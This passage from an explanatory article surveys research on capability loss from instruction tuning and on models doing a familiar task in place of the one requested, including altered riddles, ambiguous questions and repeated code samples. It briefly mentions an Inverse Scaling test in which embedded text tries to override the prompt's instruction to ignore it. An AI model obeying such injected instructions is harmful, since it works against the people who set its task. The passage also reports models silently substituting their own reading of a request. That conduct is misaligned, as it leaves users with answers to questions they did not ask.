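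In most families and sizes, base models followed the false statements at least as often as tuned models did. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed them 18.1 points more often than its base version. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed them less often than smaller ones did.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the user wants. It makes sense for a base model to go along with the false statement, because a document that begins by placing the French capital in London will probably continue that way. For someone who has made a mistake and would rather have it corrected, the tuned model's behaviour is an improvement. But a novelist who wants a story set in a France governed from London needs the model to accept the premise. The yes/no questions don't distinguish between these two users, so the result shows that behaviour changed, but not whether the change is good or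 bad.

The wording of the statement also affected how persuasive it was. Averaged over all the models, commands such as "Remember that...", appeals to authority and suppositions were more persuasive than usual, while statements with "might" and reports of what someone's brother believes were less persuasive. A sensible reader would also tend to go along with a supposition and discount a brother's opinion.

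### Narrow data and too much data

How much a model loses depends heavily on the tuning data. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) trained models on one task at a time, using 6,000 examples, and then tested them on other tasks. After training on classification, where the response is a single label, the models' scores for generating text fell by an average of 61.4% relative to the base model. After training on generation, their classification scores rose by only 0.3%.

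The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the base models were only guessing on the classification tasks and so had no ability there to lose. The first result clearly shows damage from narrow training, but not whether the models had lost the ability to write a summary or had just learned to reply with a label. Sun and Dredze suggest that a model can lose abilities that it doesn't need for the behaviour it is learning.

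Preference training can also reduce general ability more than necessary. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used direct preference optimisation to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of better and worse responses. They measured general ability as the average score on five benchmarks covering exam knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following, and alignment as the share of new pairs in which the model gave the better response a higher probability.

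| Training data (harmlessness) | General ability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 45.3 |
| All pairs | 71.4 | 53.9 |
| A random 5% | 75.8 | 52.3 |
| A selected 5% | 75.9 | 56.1 |

They selected the 5% using three measurements, one of which is how strongly the model already favours one of the two responses:

$$\Delta p = s(y_w) - s(y_l), \qquad s(y) = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

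Here $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. Dividing by $|y|$, the response's length in tokens, makes $s(y)$ an average per token. If $\Delta p$ is large and positive, the model already prefers the better response and has little to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, the model has to change a lot to reverse its preference. When Kim and colleagues trained on only the riskiest fifth of the pairs by this measure, the model lost 3.5 points of general ability. With the safest fifth, it lost 0.1 points and also gained more in alignment.

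The other two measurements are the difference in length between the responses in a pair and how closely the pair's wording resembles general benchmark data. Removing pairs with a large length difference helps protect general ability, while using the wording measure mostly improves alignment.

However, careful selection made little difference to the tax. The model lost 1.1 points with the random 5% and 0.9 with the selected 5%, compared with 5.4 with the full dataset. Most of the reduction came from training on fewer pairs, and selection mainly made those pairs more useful. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.5 points even with the full dataset, so the tax also depends on the model. Both models had already been through instruction tuning, so these figures don't include any loss from that stage.

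### When longer pretraining makes tuning worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining can make a model a worse starting point for tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They took OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and tuned each in the same way, choosing the learning rate that gave the best instruction following.

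Springer and colleagues found that a base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after tuning on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on the chatbot test AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was about as good as a tuned version pretrained on half as much text. When the researchers trained the models to handle images instead, image scores kept rising with more pretraining, but some language scores got worse.

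OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline in tests up to 3 trillion tokens, but they may not have reached the turning point. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for a 1-billion-parameter model but only about 430 for a 7-billion-parameter one. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need around 20 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. That amount is realistic, since Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, but nobody has shown that the decline does depend on the ratio.

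To study the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained very small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. The error after a change to the parameters is therefore the sum of two quantities that move in opposite directions as the number of pretraining tokens $N$ grows:

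$$E_{\text{after}}(N) = E_{\text{base}}(N) + \Delta(N)$$

As pretraining continues, the base model's error $E_{\text{base}}$ falls more and more slowly, while the damage from tuning, $\Delta$, keeps rising. The total error falls at first, then starts to rise once the damage grows faster than the base model improves. Larger changes to the parameters make this rise start earlier. Gentler tuning delays it but may also stop the model from learning the new task well.

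### Learning rates and sharpness

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the greater fragility of models pretrained for longer to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of pretraining.

In a first experiment with fine-tuning alone, researchers tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters each at a range of learning rates. Tuning lowered every model's scores on general tasks. Among versions with the same training loss on the instruction data, those trained at higher learning rates lost more, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the base model.

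Their explanation is that drift grows in proportion to the size of a step, while the benefit of a larger step tails off. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and moves the representations by 1 unit, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by only 0.16 and moves them by 2 units. To lower the loss by 0.8 takes eight small steps, with 8 units of drift, or five large ones, with 10 units. (These figures are invented, and real training is less regular.)

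The other part of the explanation is sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their current values. In theory, training by plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ lets sharpness rise only to about $2/\eta$, because in a sharper minimum the updates would overshoot and push the model out. Cutting the learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.00004 raises this limit from 5,000 to 50,000, so the model can settle into a much sharper minimum. Fine-tuning then moves it out of that minimum more easily, because even small parameter changes raise the loss.

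Language models use more complicated training algorithms, so Rofin and colleagues checked whether the prediction holds for them. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to a model's parameters and measuring how much its predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

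That timing is good evidence that the learning rate is responsible, because SmolLM3 had already trained on a great deal of text without becoming noticeably more fragile. Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning rate decay drives overtraining, "rather than token budget alone". They add that their evidence is correlational and that most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained don't fit this account easily. Their learning rates all decayed to zero, whether they had seen 4 billion tokens or 128 billion. The models pretrained for longer were still more fragile, so the final learning rate can't explain the difference. The longer runs did spend many more steps at low learning rates, which might reconcile the two results, but neither paper tests this. The decay and the amount of training probably both contribute.

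Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that still gives good performance on the task, and keeping the pretrained model from becoming too sharp, for example by shortening the learning-rate decay. Developers can also change the pretraining data. Feng and colleagues found that models kept more of a dataset through later tuning if they had seen some of it in pretraining.

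### Do breadth and responsiveness conflict?

Following instructions conflicts in one sense with predicting web text. Many requests on the web are followed by something other than an answer, so a model that answers every request predicts that text less well. In the invented moon-landing example, another request came next 57% of the time. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0.56 in those cases, and a model that gives another request a probability of only 1% has a loss of 4.6. But the worse prediction does no harm to someone who wants an explanation of the moon landing. The conflict also largely disappears if special markers show the model when it is in a chat, because it can then learn to reply there and still predict ordinary text elsewhere. PPO-ptx uses a similar separation, applying the reward to customers' prompts and the pretraining term to other text.

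The evidence mostly suggests that a model doesn't have to lose knowledge or abilities to follow instructions. How much it forgets varies greatly with the breadth and amount of the tuning data, the learning rate, and whether pretraining text is mixed in. These choices shouldn't matter so much if following instructions itself caused the forgetting. Some of the apparent loss also goes away with a better prompt.

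Small models may face a real trade-off between old and new skills, since they have fewer parameters to store both. Larger models forget less, which is consistent with this. Springer and colleagues also prove that overtraining eventually causes harm in a simplified linear model, where limiting changes to the model delays the harm but worsens performance on the new task. It isn't clear how far this proof applies to real language models.

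No method described here has removed the loss completely. PPO-ptx left gaps on three kinds of test, Llama still lost almost a point with the selected preference data, and even the lowest learning rates caused some forgetting. Most of the damage probably comes from how developers tune their models. A small loss seems normal with current methods, but it may be avoidable.

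## Doing the usual task in place of the one requested

A tuned model can have the relevant knowledge and plenty of training on instructions, and still do a different task from the one requested. Suppose a teacher pastes in a multiple-choice question and asks for a wrong answer to discuss in class. If the model gives the right answer, it has done the usual task for such a question instead. The likely cause is a task prior, a tendency learned in training to treat a certain kind of input as a certain task, regardless of the instruction.

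In terms of the task mixture described earlier, the instruction $i$ has to outweigh what the question $q$ suggests on its own:

$$\frac{p(\text{usual} \mid q, i)}{p(\text{requested} \mid q, i)} = \frac{p(\text{usual} \mid q)}{p(\text{requested} \mid q)} \times \frac{p(i \mid \text{usual}, q)}{p(i \mid \text{requested}, q)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model given only a question is 10,000 times as likely to produce the right answer as a deliberately wrong one. The prompt then adds the words "answer incorrectly". If the model treats those words as 1,000 times as likely to appear before a wrong answer as before a right one, it still favours the usual task, answering correctly, by 10 to 1. If it treats them as a million times as likely, it favours a wrong answer by 100 to 1. The instruction is clear in both cases, but in the first the model gives it too little weight.

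### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina measured this by giving tuned models each item with two different instructions. The usual instruction was to choose the correct option, identify the true sentiment of a text, or give the answer to a sum. The unusual one was to choose an incorrect option, give the opposite sentiment, or give twice the answer. Each instruction had three wordings. For multiple choice, the unusual wordings included a plain request to answer incorrectly and a request to work out the right option and then select another.

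Their failure rate counts how often a model gives the usual answer under the unusual instruction, among items it got right under the usual one:

$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{unusual}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{usual}} = y)$$

Here $y$ is the true answer and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer under each instruction. Suppose a model gets eight of ten questions right when asked for the right option, and still gives the right option for six of those eight when asked for a wrong one. Its failure rate is 6/8, or 75%. The measure excludes the other two questions because they don't show that the model could do the usual task. Without this exclusion, a weak model would appear to follow the instruction well. If it got only two of the ten questions right, and gave only those two right answers when asked for wrong ones, its failure rate would be 20% instead of 100%.

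The models were five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. These are the failure rates on five of the nine datasets, in per cent, averaged over the three wordings:

| Parameters | Reading (RACE-Middle) | Science (ARC-Challenge) | Film reviews | Financial news | Sums (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
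| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

On RACE-Middle, a set of school reading questions, the smallest model chose the right option 70% of the time when asked to. When asked for a wrong option, it still chose the right one on 95.72% of the questions it had answered correctly before. For the largest model, this failure rate was 4.15%. Random guessing would give a failure rate of 25% on these questions and 50% on sentiment, so the small models did much worse than chance.

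The averages combine very different failure rates for different wordings. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. Since the average was 57%, the model must have failed on under 7% of items with one wording and over 80% with another. Farajidizaji and Raina found this sensitivity mostly in the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, where the tendencies to do the usual task and the requested one seem to be about equally strong.

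MultiArith is the exception to the improvement with size. The largest model solved 97% of its sums, compared with 78% for the 9-billion-parameter model, but had a higher failure rate, 17.73% compared with 5.19%. The dataset has only 180 problems, and the largest model's failure rates on the other two sets of sums were 5.6% and 1.4%. The reversal is therefore a reason not to assume that size always helps, but it is weak evidence of a trend. The small models' failure rates on MultiArith are even less certain. The 2-billion-parameter model solved about 6% of the sums, so its failure rate is based on only around 11 problems.

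A low failure rate on sums also doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction. If the sum is 12 and the model is asked for twice that, an answer of 20 is wrong, but it isn't counted as a failure because the model didn't give the usual answer of 12.

The study covers one model family and one kind of unusual instruction per task. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning mode. In the multiple-choice and sentiment tests, they determined the model's answer by comparing the scores of the permitted answers at the first token, so the model could not write down the right option before choosing another. For sums, the model could write a response, but they instructed it to give only the final answer. These restrictions probably make the unusual instruction harder to follow than in an ordinary chat.

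### Larger models with room to reason

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, let models reason step by step before answering. They took questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks and added simple instructions about the answer, such as writing it in capitals, writing it backwards, adding one to it if it was a number, or sorting the incorrect options. They tested 19 tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Every model did worse with the added instructions than when it had only to give the letter of the right option:

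| Model | Letter of the right option | Text of the right option | Average with other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 77% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 73% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 77% | 52% |

The middle column is the best evidence of a task prior. Copying an option takes hardly any more skill than naming its letter, but a common error was to keep giving letters. The large models' scores fell by only a few points.

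The last column is harder to interpret because writing a phrase backwards is difficult for a model that processes text in tokens, so a low score may reflect a lack of skill. Murthy and colleagues separated knowledge errors from instruction-following errors. But they counted unchanged answers and answers with misplaced capitals as the same kind of error, although only an unchanged answer suggests that the model did the usual task.

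Instructions could also have too much influence. Accuracy fell by 5 to 20% in models of every size even when the instruction shouldn't have affected the answer, such as an instruction to add one to a numerical answer when the answer was a word. A task prior can't explain this drop, because the usual answer was also the one the instruction required. The study therefore shows that large models had trouble combining a question with an instruction, but it doesn't show that habit was the main reason.

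### Altered versions of famous problems

A model's training text may contain many copies of a famous riddle and its answer, as well as other text in the same format. Researchers can test the effect of this repetition by changing a detail of the riddle so that the famous answer no longer fits.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 riddles from the internet. In one, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so there is nothing to solve. They gave nine models each riddle and each altered version ten times, in separate requests, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 adults six items each. When grading, they accepted unintended answers that made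 sense.

| | Original riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People did better on the altered versions, which are easier. The models did much worse on them, and about 91% of their errors there came from answering as if the question had a trick.

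To find out whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the original riddles and asked it to continue them word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (43% higher odds per standard deviation of recall) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (24% lower odds). This is good evidence that knowing the original hurts performance on the altered version, because a model that was simply more capable should have done better on both.

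*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop on logic puzzles. The study tested six closed and five open models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions of them, which were often trivially easy. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the variants the best score was 59.7%, from OpenAI's o3, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and the open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

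One of the puzzles asks which of three rooms is safest: one on fire, one with armed killers, or one with lions that haven't eaten for three years. The answer is the room with the lions, because they would have starved to death. In a variant, the lions haven't eaten for only three days, but a model still chose their room and said they would be dead or extremely weak. That explanation fits the original puzzle but is wrong about lions that have gone three days without food.

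Some wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes rather than recalled solutions, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and not assume the standard interpretation. It raised the open models' accuracy by 5 to 10 points but left most of the errors in place.

### Does reasoning help?

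Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that this often made the problem worse, even though it ought to help models notice an altered detail. One of their puzzles is based on the Fibonacci rabbits, an exercise in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the reader works out how many pairs there will be. In their version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without reasoning gave this answer, but a reasoning model dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and used the Fibonacci numbers instead.

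The full test has 80 altered puzzles on ten themes and 84 altered maths problems. Several of the models can run with reasoning turned on or off, which gives a clean comparison. These are their accuracies on the puzzles:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

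To find out whether the models had misread the altered condition or had read it and then dropped it, Jang and colleagues had another model check the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of reasoning for signs that it had taken the condition in. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B passed this check 96% of the time but got only 37% of the answers right. The check was loose, since it required only that part of the reasoning resemble the reference solution, but a gap that large suggests that the model usually took in the condition at first.

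They then traced how the reasoning drifted. They turned each paragraph into a vector and measured its cosine similarity, a standard measure of closeness in meaning, to the solution of the original problem and to that of the altered one. For a chain of $p$ paragraphs, the "contamination ratio" is

$$S = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{sim}(r_j, r_{\text{original}}) > \text{sim}(r_j, r_{\text{altered}})\big]$$

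where $r_j$ is the $j$th paragraph and the bracket counts as 1 if the paragraph is closer to the original's solution. Accuracy held up until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio tended to grow as the reasoning went on.

If a model's reasoning drifts towards the original problem, stopping it early should help. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. But its accuracy on the original AIME problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%, so the limit isn't a practical remedy.

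The maths results need caution, because three of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print are faulty. One asks for all real $x$ such that

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$$

The answer key gives $x = 3$ or $x = -1$, but $x = -1$ makes the denominator zero. A model that correctly answers 3 would get no credit. Another problem asks for the smallest positive value of $(abc - def)/(ghi)$, where the letters are different numbers from 1 to 9 and $a$ to $f$ are consecutive in some order. The key gives 1/36, but

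$$\frac{2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 - 1 \cdot 4 \cdot 6}{7 \cdot 8 \cdot 9} = \frac{1}{84}$$

is smaller. A third asks for a minimum that doesn't exist. Errors like these could penalise the more careful version of a model, which is just the comparison the test is meant to make. The puzzles have simpler answers and are better evidence.

Reasoning seems to help models solve the puzzle variants of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. For all three companies, the "thinking" model scored higher than the "non-thinking" one, and o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. However, the accuracy figures show that each pair consists of two different models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the better scores may come from a newer or larger model rather than from reasoning. In tests by Jang and colleagues, more reasoning effort also raised the score of OpenAI's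 o4-mini on one set of altered maths problems from 26.5% to 38.5%.

Reasoning can help a model work through an unusual condition, but it can also lead the model to replace that condition with a familiar one. Which happens more often seems to depend on the model, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Qwen3 models show.

### When size helps and when it hurts

The idea that a model's knowledge of familiar text can interfere with instructions predates today's chatbots. In 2022, researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes. No entry met the standard for the larger prizes.

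Four winning tasks set the prompt against something the model had learned in pretraining:

- In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors".
- In Memo Trap, it has to write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently.
- In Redefine, it has to use a new meaning for a familiar symbol, for example treating π as 462.
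- In Prompt Injection, the prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and that text contains one.

In the Resisting Correction task, small models usually repeated the mistake as asked, while larger ones corrected it more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and therefore less on the prompt. Other winning tasks contained an easier task that a model could do by mistake. NeQA, for instance, consists of ordinary questions with "not" inserted. A model could get these wrong by answering the original questions.

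These findings don't carry over directly to assistants, because most of the models in the contest had only been through pretraining. The trends were also unstable. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again in even larger ones. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on all 11 tasks either followed this U shape or stayed flat.

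The odds formula at the start of this section suggests why increasing model size could either help or hurt. A larger model has learned familiar text better, which raises the odds of the usual task, but it also uses the instruction better, which lowers them. Size should hurt when the prompt matches familiar text almost word for word and only a small detail, such as one misspelt word, indicates a different task. It should help when the prompt states outright that the usual answer is not wanted.

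The evidence fits this fairly well. Farajidizaji and Raina stated the unusual task explicitly, and the models' failure rates fell steeply with size. The large models that adopted flipped labels, described earlier, had up to 32 examples of the new rule. The Qwen3.5 results also hint at the U shape, since failure rates on all three multiple-choice datasets were higher for the 2-billion-parameter model than for the 0.8-billion one, then fell at larger sizes. But on two of the datasets the rise was no larger than the variation between wordings, so it may not be real.

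Memorising riddles doesn't necessarily make a model fail on altered versions of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same share of the riddles, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Claude solved 35%. A difference in training presumably explains the gap, but the published results don't show what it is.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones without any unusual instruction. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares models with up to 10 billion parameters to those with at least 70 billion on 1,485 benchmark problems. The small models did better on 115 of them (7.7%), averaging 66.1% to the large models' 41.5%. The analysis selected these problems because the large models did worse on them, so the size of the gap is not surprising. The result suggests that size hurts only on a small minority of ordinary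 problems.

### Could the user have made a mistake?

When a model answers the original version of an altered puzzle, one could argue that it is making a sensible guess about what the user wants, much like reading past a spelling mistake. People often misremember famous puzzles, and someone who gets a detail wrong probably wants the answer to the original.

This is a good defence for some test items. In one *PHANTOM RECALL* variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely any two are to collide. The official answer is zero, because they all walk the same way. But the ants can't pick at random from a single option, so the sentence reads like a botched version of the original puzzle, in which each ant picks a random direction and the answer is 3/4. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one response stated that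 it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it seems harsh to mark that answer as a failure.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised puzzles when a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended, and rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. Some doubtful items evidently remained. They also graded each response only against the official answer, even where another explanation was plausible.

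The defence that the model was correcting a typo doesn't work for the rabbit puzzle, because "permanently infertile" is very unlikely to be a typing error. In another puzzle, Jang and colleagues wrote that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known exercise in moving discs between pegs. A reasoning model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway, though a whole denial is very unlikely to be typed by accident.

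Jang and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions as written. With three versions of this hint, accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. Suspicion of an error therefore seems to account for some of the failures, but it is hard to say how many because the faulty answer keys make it unclear what score a perfect model would get.

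If the wording of an altered riddle naturally suggested the original, people should also have looked for a trick. They did so on 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people had unlimited time and the models had their reasoning mode off. Each person also answered three original and three altered riddles, and so could learn that some had no trick, while the models saw each riddle on its own. Even so, a fourfold difference is hard to explain by the wording alone.

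Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that looking for a trick is statistically rational because almost every riddle in the training text has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the content called for a trick. Both points can be true, since the training statistics explain why a model looks for a trick and the prompt contains enough information to show that there isn't one.

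Even when a mistake is likely, silently answering a different question is a poor way to handle it. A model could say that infertile rabbits never multiply, so there will always be one pair, and add the usual answer in case the user meant the classic puzzle. That would serve both the person who changed the puzzle on purpose and the one who misremembered it. (Requests that truly have several readings are the subject of the next section.)

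### How common is the failure now?

The tests described here can't measure how often models fail this way in everyday use, because researchers chose the items to provoke the failure. Most everyday requests don't closely resemble a famous problem that has a different answer.

These studies do show that newer models can still fail often on such items. The most recent models are in *The Riddle Riddle*, where eight of nine solved fewer than 60% of the altered versions. The ninth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 86%, up from 47% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But all nine answered with reasoning turned off, which is not how people usually use them for hard problems. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so the failure rate of those models with reasoning on is unknown.

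## Settling on one reading of an unclear request

The models did a different task from the one stated in the altered puzzles. Many real requests, by contrast, don't contain enough information to determine the task. For example, "Send the report to the team" may not specify which report or which team. Given an underspecified request, a model can look for the missing information, ask for it, or guess and say that it is guessing. Models mostly pick one reading and proceed as if the user had stated it.

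### Misreading the task and doing it badly

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* divides the path from a request to a response into four stages:

$$z^* \longrightarrow m \longrightarrow Z \longrightarrow A$$

Here $z^*$ is the task the sender has in mind, $m$ is the message, $Z$ is the task the receiver infers, and $A$ is what the receiver does. An interpretation error occurs when $Z$ differs from $z^*$. In the simplest case, an execution error occurs when the receiver infers the right task but does it badly. The paper is about models that message each other, but the scheme works equally well for a person and a model.

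The request for a person's name mentioned at the start comes from this paper, where the question is "Who designed this building?" Suppose the building is the Heydar Aliyev Centre in Baku, which Zaha Hadid designed:

| Task the model infers | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person | Zaha Hadid | Success |
| Name the person | Frank Gehry | Execution error |
| Name the profession | An architect | Interpretation error |
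| Name the firm | Zaha Hadid Architects | Interpretation error that a lenient grader may miss |

The errors need different remedies. The person who got "An architect" can ask again for a name, but rewording the question won't help if the model hasn't learned who designed the building.

In practice, misinterpreting a task and carrying it out incorrectly can be hard to tell apart, because the task the model inferred isn't visible. If a photo shows two buildings and the model correctly names the architect of the wrong one, the reply looks like an execution error. In the paper's method, the model is shown the message in a separate call and chooses between the intended task, a similar task, and "none of these". This estimates how often a given model misinterprets a message, but it can't establish why a particular answer was wrong, and seeing the options may change how the model interprets the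 message.

### Questions with a piece missing

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, wrote two versions of 142 factual questions. One version was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo led. The other left out the main thing the question was about, so it became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions, and the researchers scored them against the same answer key:

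| Outcome | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Wrong answers didn't become more common overall, because the models asked or declined a third of the time. But when they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The comparison is fairer on the 469 occasions when a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of these it was right only with the complete version, and in 20 only with the incomplete one. (Some of the shortened questions still gave strong hints, which explains how models got nearly a third of them right.)

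Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions named an assumed referent or mentioned that something was missing. In the rest, the models treated the question as complete, much as InstructGPT accepted false premises. Wrong answers contained hedges such as "I think" about as often for incomplete questions (27.3%) as for complete ones (22.3%). The system prompt instructed the models to be concise, and they ran with little or no reasoning, so they may ask for clarification more often in other settings.

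Models ask for clarification far less often when a question looks complete. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions from Google searches. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave six other models questions from the same source, and the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 3% of the time.

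The contrast with 33.7% makes sense because "this chief" obviously leaves out which chief is meant, while only someone who knows of three films would notice anything wrong with the question about Annie. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) noticed something similar in *LHAW* when they removed details from longer tasks. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, because the agents tended to assume confidently that they knew which file it was.

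Su and Cardie argue that the models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly classified the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of them. However, most did noticeably worse on clear questions, which they often called ambiguous too. Part of their apparent awareness is therefore a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when asked about ambiguity. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking for clarification is real, but smaller than the 60% to 80% figures suggest.

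### Ten programs and one reading

Some tools for detecting unclear requests sample a model's response repeatedly and ask the user a question only if the samples disagree. They assume that a model will interpret an unclear request differently on different attempts. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this assumption in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, using ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of the descriptions of 378 short Python tasks.

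Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task. Richter and Papadakis counted two programs as equivalent if they gave the same output on every test input. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw in the task description, all ten programs were equivalent for 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks. The model settled on a single wrong behaviour in 23% to 55% of tasks, compared with about 10% for the original descriptions.

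One task from the original benchmark asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and strings. Claude consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer. This counted as a failure, though it was a sensible reading of a bad description, and a human programmer might well have chosen it. Some of the other failures are probably ordinary bugs. More importantly, agreement between the samples gave no warning that the answers would fail.

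A little arithmetic shows why ten samples are so uninformative. If a model gives one reading a probability of 95%, all ten samples will follow that reading $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time. To be 95% confident that all other readings together have a probability below 1%, one needs enough agreeing samples $k$ that

$$0.99^k \leq 0.05$$

which takes about 300. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one attempt at each. Even then, the samples would only reveal what the model is likely to write. If it has learned to favour one reading strongly, no amount of sampling will recover what this particular user meant.

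In simulated conversations, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed. This raised its success rate on the ambiguous tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% it scored with the original descriptions. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, it returned a wrong program without asking anything.

### Research reports that answer a broader question

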